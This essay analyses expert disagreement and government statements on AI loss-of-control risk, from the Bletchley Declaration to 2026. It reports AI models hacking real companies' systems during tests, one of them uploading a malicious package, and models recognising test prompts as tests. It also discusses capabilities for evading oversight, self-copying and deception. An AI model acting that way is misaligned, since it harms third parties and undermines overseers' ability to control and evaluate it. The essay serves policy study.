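The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report acknowledges that its contributors are divided. Hinton and Russell, who have both warned of catastrophe, were senior advisers to both full editions, as was Narayanan. Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani belonged to both writing groups.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan set out their current position in "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026). They call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this ends in superintelligence. They expect the speed of human and organisational change to determine how quickly AI has its effects. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones, and they call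 society's resilience the most neglected defence.

This position is very different from the claim that AI is hype. It also doesn't fit well in the 2026 edition's "implausible" camp, whose arguments are about missing capabilities and good monitoring. Narayanan and Hinton now seem to disagree less about whether AI will be powerful than about how much power people will give it and how fast.

### Evidence about capabilities

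Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement to capabilities, propensity and deployment environment, the three factors they think loss of control requires. Most of the evidence is about capabilities.

The UK government had little evidence to draw on in 2023. Language models could keep up coherent lies in simple deception games, and larger models lied more persuasively. In an online study, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with the help of a language model that favoured one opinion. In a survey afterwards, they were considerably more likely to agree with the model's opinion. The study shows that a model can shift people's views without their asking it to, but it did not test whether a model would try to gain influence.

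By the 2025 edition, companies were testing for the relevant abilities directly. Before releasing its o1 models, OpenAI carried out or commissioned tests of all ten capabilities on Bengio's list. The models showed rudimentary versions of several, and one outside organisation reported "strong capability advances" in inferring what others believe and want. Bengio called the overall progress modest and noted that researchers still lacked widely accepted benchmarks for many of the capabilities.

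The 2026 edition relies heavily on the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system can complete in half its attempts. It has doubled about every seven months since 2019. According to the Key Update, it rose from 18 minutes to over two hours in a year on a set of software and reasoning tasks. But Bengio and colleagues also write that agents could "reliably" complete coding tasks of only about half an hour. Both can be true, because doing a task reliably means succeeding more than half the time. Reliability matters more for loss of control, because a plan with ten steps that each work half the time succeeds only about once in a thousand attempts.

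The UK AI Security Institute tested whether models could do the tasks needed to copy themselves and keep running. The models did well on tasks related to obtaining computing power, and less consistently on others. They couldn't reliably pass the identity checks required to open a cloud computing account. The 2026 edition shows results for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, which their developers had already replaced with newer models when the edition appeared.

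The 2026 edition has the heading "Long-term autonomous operation is not yet feasible". That was a fair summary of the models of late 2025, when agents lost track of their progress and failed if something unexpected happened, but it is no longer true in general. If the time horizon had merely kept doubling every seven months, it would have grown from two hours in October 2025 to about eight by December 2026. Live Science (September 2026), in "Why would you ruin your career?", reported that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had worked for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

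That result shows large groups of agents can keep a difficult project going for days. But OpenAI supplied the computers, a proof checker could confirm the answer, and nobody was trying to stop the agents. An AI system that had escaped control would have none of these advantages. The 2026 edition's finding about long tasks is now out of date, but there is less reason to revise its finding that no system could hold out against determined opposition.

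### Evidence about behaviour and deployment

The evidence about propensity was mostly from laboratories until this year. Bengio and colleagues report that leading models now regularly recognise test prompts as tests. This is a problem for everyone in the debate, because good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model recognises the test. They had warned in the Key Update that the evidence came from a small number of studies and that it was very uncertain what it meant outside the laboratory.

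Anthropic (September 2026), in "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents", examined four cases from summer 2026 in which its Claude models broke into other people's real systems during cybersecurity tests. Its staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

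Meta and Google have confirmed similar break-ins by their own models (CNN, "An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing", August 2026; The Indian Express, "Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI", September 2026), so the problem isn't limited to one company's training.

Doubters can fairly point out that people had told the Claude models to attack something and had misinformed them about what it was. The models were doing their assigned task and showed no sign of a goal of their own. But the scenarios in the official reports require only a capable system that keeps going when it has reason to stop, as these models did, and not one that wants power. Bengio warned in 2025 that economic incentives may bias what companies report about their own systems. Anthropic presumably had an incentive to blame the configuration error alone, and its verdict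 is more credible because it did not.

Deployment has the least evidence of the three. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic incentives to push more advanced systems into critical sectors. This is plausible, but it is a forecast, and the 2026 chapter on loss of control gives no figure for how many AI systems already have access to critical infrastructure. The UK government did cite a relevant survey in 2023, by the consultancy Deloitte, in which 43% of people who used generative AI wrongly believed it always produced factually correct answers. People who believe that will give AI too much authority. The summer's incidents also show that an environment can be dangerous by accident, since nobody at Anthropic decided to give the models access to those systems.

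### How the differences multiply

Severe loss of control requires all three conditions, so an expert's overall probability is the product of three probabilities, one for each condition. The figures below are invented to illustrate this.

| Condition | Worried expert (invented) | Doubtful expert (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| AI gains the capabilities | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| It uses them harmfully, if it has them | 0.7 | 0.1 |
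| People deploy it where it can succeed, given both | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| All three | about 50% | 0.6% |

Neither expert is certain about any of the three conditions. Their estimates differ by a factor of three on the first, seven on the second and four on the third. Multiplied together, these differences make a factor of 84, so one expert would call loss of control as likely as not and the other would call it very unlikely.

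The example also suggests why a year of rapid progress hasn't ended the argument. If the doubtful expert accepts that the capabilities are coming and raises that probability from 0.3 to 0.9, the total rises only to 1.8%, because the doubts about behaviour and deployment remain. Evidence about those two conditions, such as the summer's incidents, ought to change this expert's estimate more than another benchmark record would.

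Real estimates are more complicated because the conditions aren't independent. Competition speeds up both the development of AI and its deployment, so an expert who multiplies the probabilities as if they were independent will get too low a figure. The table also covers only loss of control, and extinction would need a further step that the reports barely describe.

A low total probability doesn't settle what to do, either. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) argues that a very severe event can be just as worrying at a low probability as a milder one at a high probability. On this view, both invented experts might support precautions. The argument is sound, but it needs a probability that somebody has reason to believe. Otherwise, a bad enough outcome would justify almost any expense, however small the probability.

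### Surveys and the missing numbers

The passages on loss of control and existential risk in the two UK papers and both full editions give no probability of extinction. In Annex A, the UK government reported estimates of when human-level AI might arrive. Surveys from 2011 to 2022 gave it a 50% chance by dates ranging from 2040 to 2068, and the experts government staff consulted gave dates from 2025 to 2070, or said never. The closest the annex comes to a probability of extinction is a note citing a 2023 article by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, which questions the claim that half of all AI researchers see a one-in-ten chance of AI wiping out humanity.

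In 2026, Bengio and colleagues cited two surveys as evidence that experts disagree, but left out the results. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Depending on how the question was worded, 38% to 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk?* (2025), by Severin Field, surveyed 111 AI experts. They fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that very different goals can lead a system to seek the same things, such as avoiding shutdown. The least worried experts knew the least about such ideas, perhaps because learning about them makes people worry, or because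 worried people read about them.

One objection to describing camps without numbers is that it hides how opinion is distributed. "Some" and "others" could describe an evenly split field or one with a handful of dissenters on either side. A minister who read only the 2026 chapter wouldn't learn that, in a large survey, roughly four in ten researchers put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more, while about half or more put it lower.

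There are reasons to leave the figures out. The UK government warned in Annex A that surveys of this kind can have small samples, poor design and selection bias, and that their definitions differ. Researchers who build AI models aren't necessarily good at forecasting what society will do with them. Bengio and colleagues wrote in the 2024 interim report that expert opinion could offer guidance where research was scarce, but that "it cannot replace research".

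These are reasons to print the figures with warnings, as the UK government did with the dates for human-level AI. The 2026 edition includes forecasts of AI capabilities that its writers developed with the Forecasting Research Institute, so they don't object to forecasts in general. Its chapter on loss of control also lists the lack of "uncertainty estimation" among the gaps in the evidence. A few lines of survey results would have shown that too many people are worried to dismiss them as a fringe, though not how likely extinction is.

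## What governments have said in their own name

The disagreement described so far is among experts. Governments themselves have endorsed far less, and their best-known text, the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, doesn't contain the phrase "loss of control".

### The wording of the Bletchley Declaration

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, discusses control almost entirely in one paragraph about frontier AI. The signatories wrote that substantial risks may arise from misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They didn't define "issues of control", a phrase that covers both a chatbot that ignores its developer's instructions and a system that nobody could ever switch off.

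They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about AI amplifying risks such as disinformation. As worded, the concern about the first two covers issues of control as well as misuse, but deliberate misuse is the more familiar threat in all three areas.

The strongest sentence in the Bletchley Declaration refers to the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". Unintentional harm could come from a system that had escaped control, or from an accident with a system that people could still switch off. The signatories didn't define "catastrophic", which would surely also cover an engineered pandemic that killed a million people. They didn't mention extinction or an existential threat, and they described no pathway, although the UK's discussion paper had set out two a week earlier.

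The governments made modest commitments. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies, which might differ from country to country. They mention control once more, when they encourage developers to be open about their plans for preventing "misuse and issues of control".

### How people read it

In its press release, the UK government (2023) called the declaration a "world-first agreement" and stressed that the United States and China had joined it. In *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer*, Meyer (2023) found few firm commitments or tangible measures, which did not surprise him in a compromise between rivals. He still called it a promising start on a subject that few people had considered a serious threat before 2023.

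The Bletchley Declaration is good evidence that 28 governments and the EU were willing to acknowledge a problem of control in writing (New Zealand joined them in October 2024). But it is poor evidence that they believed in any particular danger, because its vague wording probably made it easier for them to agree. Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) reported that the countries had all agreed AI "poses a potentially catastrophic risk to humanity". The outlet added the words "to humanity", which turn catastrophic harm of unspecified size into something close to extinction.

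### The roundtable on loss of control

People at the summit discussed the subject much more frankly than the declaration suggests. The UK government published summaries of the first day's eight roundtables in *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). Josephine Teo, Singapore's communications minister, chaired the roundtable on loss of control.

According to the summary of her session, the AI systems of the time were relatively easy to control. They needed human prompting, generally failed when asked to plan towards a goal, and could do little in the real world. In the summary's account, they posed no existential risk, and it was unclear whether anyone could ever build systems that would substantially evade human control, but there was too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future systems. This last point repeats a sentence from Annex A almost word for word, so it isn't an independent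 judgement.

The new policy suggestion was that more substantive action might be suitable in the near term, such as tighter limits on parts of frontier AI development or "potentially even a pause". This would let people benefit from existing AI while safety work continued, but it would depend on governments being able to stop bad actors from evading the rules.

No country agreed to this. The UK published the summaries as chair of the summit and said they were not a UK policy document. They don't record who raised the idea of a pause or how many participants favored it, so it would be wrong to cite the passage as a proposal by the governments present.

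The document also uses "existential threat" in its summary of the next roundtable, but there it means a threat to democracy, human rights and equality from AI already in use.

The reasons for calling AI easy to control are out of date. The OpenAI agents that broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems this summer could plan and act on real computers. That doesn't make them an existential risk, but it would be misleading to quote the summary's reassurance as if it applied to current models.

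### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

Governments made their most specific statement about control six months later, at the AI Seoul Summit. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a statement recognising that severe risks could come from a model's capability or propensity "to evade human oversight", including by circumventing safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, and copying and adapting itself without permission. The declaration signed the day before by the leaders of ten countries and the EU doesn't mention loss of control. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by the Australian government, includes both texts.

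This fits what the expert reports call active loss of control. The ministers also suggested judging models by their capabilities, propensities and deployment contexts, nearly two years before the International AI Safety Report organised its chapter around the same three factors. They didn't mention extinction. China attended the ministers' meetings but didn't join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). Brazil and Ireland, which had joined the Bletchley Declaration, are also missing from the list of countries that joined, so China's absence doesn't necessarily mean it objected to the passage on oversight.

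The ministers hoped to have proposals on when such risks become severe ready before the Paris summit, but the Paris statement contains none. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the statement and listed 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission as signatories. They commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their work on AI safety and promised to keep addressing risks to "information integrity", but did not mention losing control. Business Standard reported that the United States and the UK refused to sign. Both had signed the much more explicit Seoul statement under previous governments.

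In New Delhi, governments dropped the subject almost completely. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries as endorsers, including the United States, China and Russia, as well as the EU and a UN agricultural fund. It doesn't contain the words "risk" or "safety". Governments at Bletchley had called a deeper understanding of AI's potential risks "especially urgent", whereas in New Delhi they noted that it "remains important" to understand AI's "potential security aspects" more deeply. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that the declaration included no concrete commitments.

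| Text | United States | China | Wording on control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | yes | yes | "unintended issues of control" |
| Seoul Declaration (2024) | yes | no | none |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement (2024) | yes | no | "evade human oversight" |
| Paris statement (2025) | no | yes | none |
| New Delhi Declaration (2026) | yes | yes | none |

Bletchley is therefore the only one of these summits where the United States and China both endorsed a sentence about control. The later silence doesn't show that governments had stopped worrying, because hosts strongly influence a summit's subject, and the Paris and New Delhi texts are mostly about access to AI, jobs, energy and economic growth.

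### The United States and the 2026 report

The United States had a nominee from the Department of Commerce on the advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report in 2025, but none in 2026. Bengio confirmed that American officials gave feedback on earlier versions of the 2026 edition but declined to back the final one.

The reason isn't public, and the department didn't respond to a request for comment. Officials may have disliked the content, or the administration may have been pulling out of international agreements. It left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026, shortly before the report came out.

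The United States was probably avoiding international texts on AI safety and governance, though this is an inference from a handful of cases. Vice President JD Vance had told the Paris AI summit that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", which suggests a dislike of the subject. The United States had also strongly opposed all multilateral AI governance initiatives at a UN Security Council debate, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. Axios (2025) noted that no American official spoke at an event on "red lines" for AI during the UN General Assembly that September. But the United States endorsed the New Delhi Declaration about two weeks after the report appeared, so it wasn't refusing every international text on AI.

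None of this shows that American officials disputed the chapter on loss of control. The practical effect was also small, because the report does not bind any government.

### British officials and Parliament

On 16 October 2025, Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic security service MI5, said in his annual speech on threats that autonomous AI might one day "evade human oversight and control". He said it would be "reckless" to ignore AI's potential to cause harm, though he was generally optimistic about technology and was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios". The Independent (2025) reported that British spies had begun work on "rogue" AI.

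McCallum discussed loss of control separately from what people were already doing with AI. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that he described terrorists using AI for propaganda and reconnaissance, and states using it to manipulate elections and improve cyberattacks. He gave no probability for loss of control and didn't mention extinction. The speech matters mainly because the head of a security service said his organisation should prepare for the problem.

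The House of Lords Library quoted the speech at length in a briefing for a debate in January 2026. The briefing also quotes the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, who had said that loss of control "is taken seriously by many experts and warrants close attention". Narayan was careful to attribute the worry to experts and to commit the government only to paying attention.

The government has done more than that. Its AI Security Institute has one team working on ways to stop AI systems from undermining human control and another funding alignment research. It also commissioned RAND to study how to prepare for loss-of-control emergencies. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, but the government had not published a bill to introduce them when the Library wrote its briefing.

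The briefing is background research for members, not a statement by the House of Lords or the government. Much of its account of loss of control comes from the 2025 International AI Safety Report and Annex A, so it adds little independent evidence. It also summarises the Bletchley Declaration as a call to understand risks "including loss of control", a phrase that does not appear in the declaration.

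### Chinese party and state media

Meyer noted in 2023 that several Chinese academics at the Bletchley summit had signed a statement about AI's "existential risk to humanity". He wrote that this was not yet China's official position but might show how that position would change.

Three years later, something similar appeared in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing added that during an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, it might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and could even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, as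 cited in "Trump on superintelligence" (LessWrong, November 2026).

The passage is more explicit than any of the summit texts, because it mentions human survival and a way AI could threaten it. But it is one sentence in a long essay about unequal access to AI, slow and fragmented international rules, and export controls. Qing Yuan used the sentence to argue that no country can manage such risks alone. An essay in a party journal indicates what the party is willing to print, but it isn't a government commitment.

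Another Chinese article, Zhong Yan's (2026) *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), appeared on *Qiushi*'s website in July and discussed the break-in at Hugging Face. It quotes Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI escapes control completely, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun's reply that people are projecting their own behaviour onto machines. Zhong Yan concluded that more and more people see the risk as real, and blamed the break-in on America's market-driven approach to AI.

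In October the state news agency Xinhua published a more cautious article, *AI越界警示* (2026) ("A warning about AI crossing the line"), by Hu Naying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. Hu wrote that the recent incidents don't prove that AI is generally out of control or conscious, but do show that safety measures lag behind capabilities. In the institute's own tests, some frontier models had exceeded their authorisation and attacked real systems under particular conditions.

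The warnings are politically useful to China, which wants fewer export controls and more say in international rules, but that doesn't make them insincere. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reported in September 2026 that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks that worried researchers at Anthropic.

### Definitions in law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, as the German Marshall Fund explains in *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* These incidents include loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. The law doesn't define loss of control, so what companies must report under that heading depends mostly on whether someone was killed or injured.

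The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, whether or not anyone is hurt. The UN panel later used a similar definition. The code is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted it.

One of the AI Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its binding articles, also repeats the Bletchley Declaration's wording about "unintended issues of control" in a list of risks that international approaches have identified. The declaration did not commit anyone to regulate, but regulators and courts can now use its wording when they interpret the Act, which binds companies.
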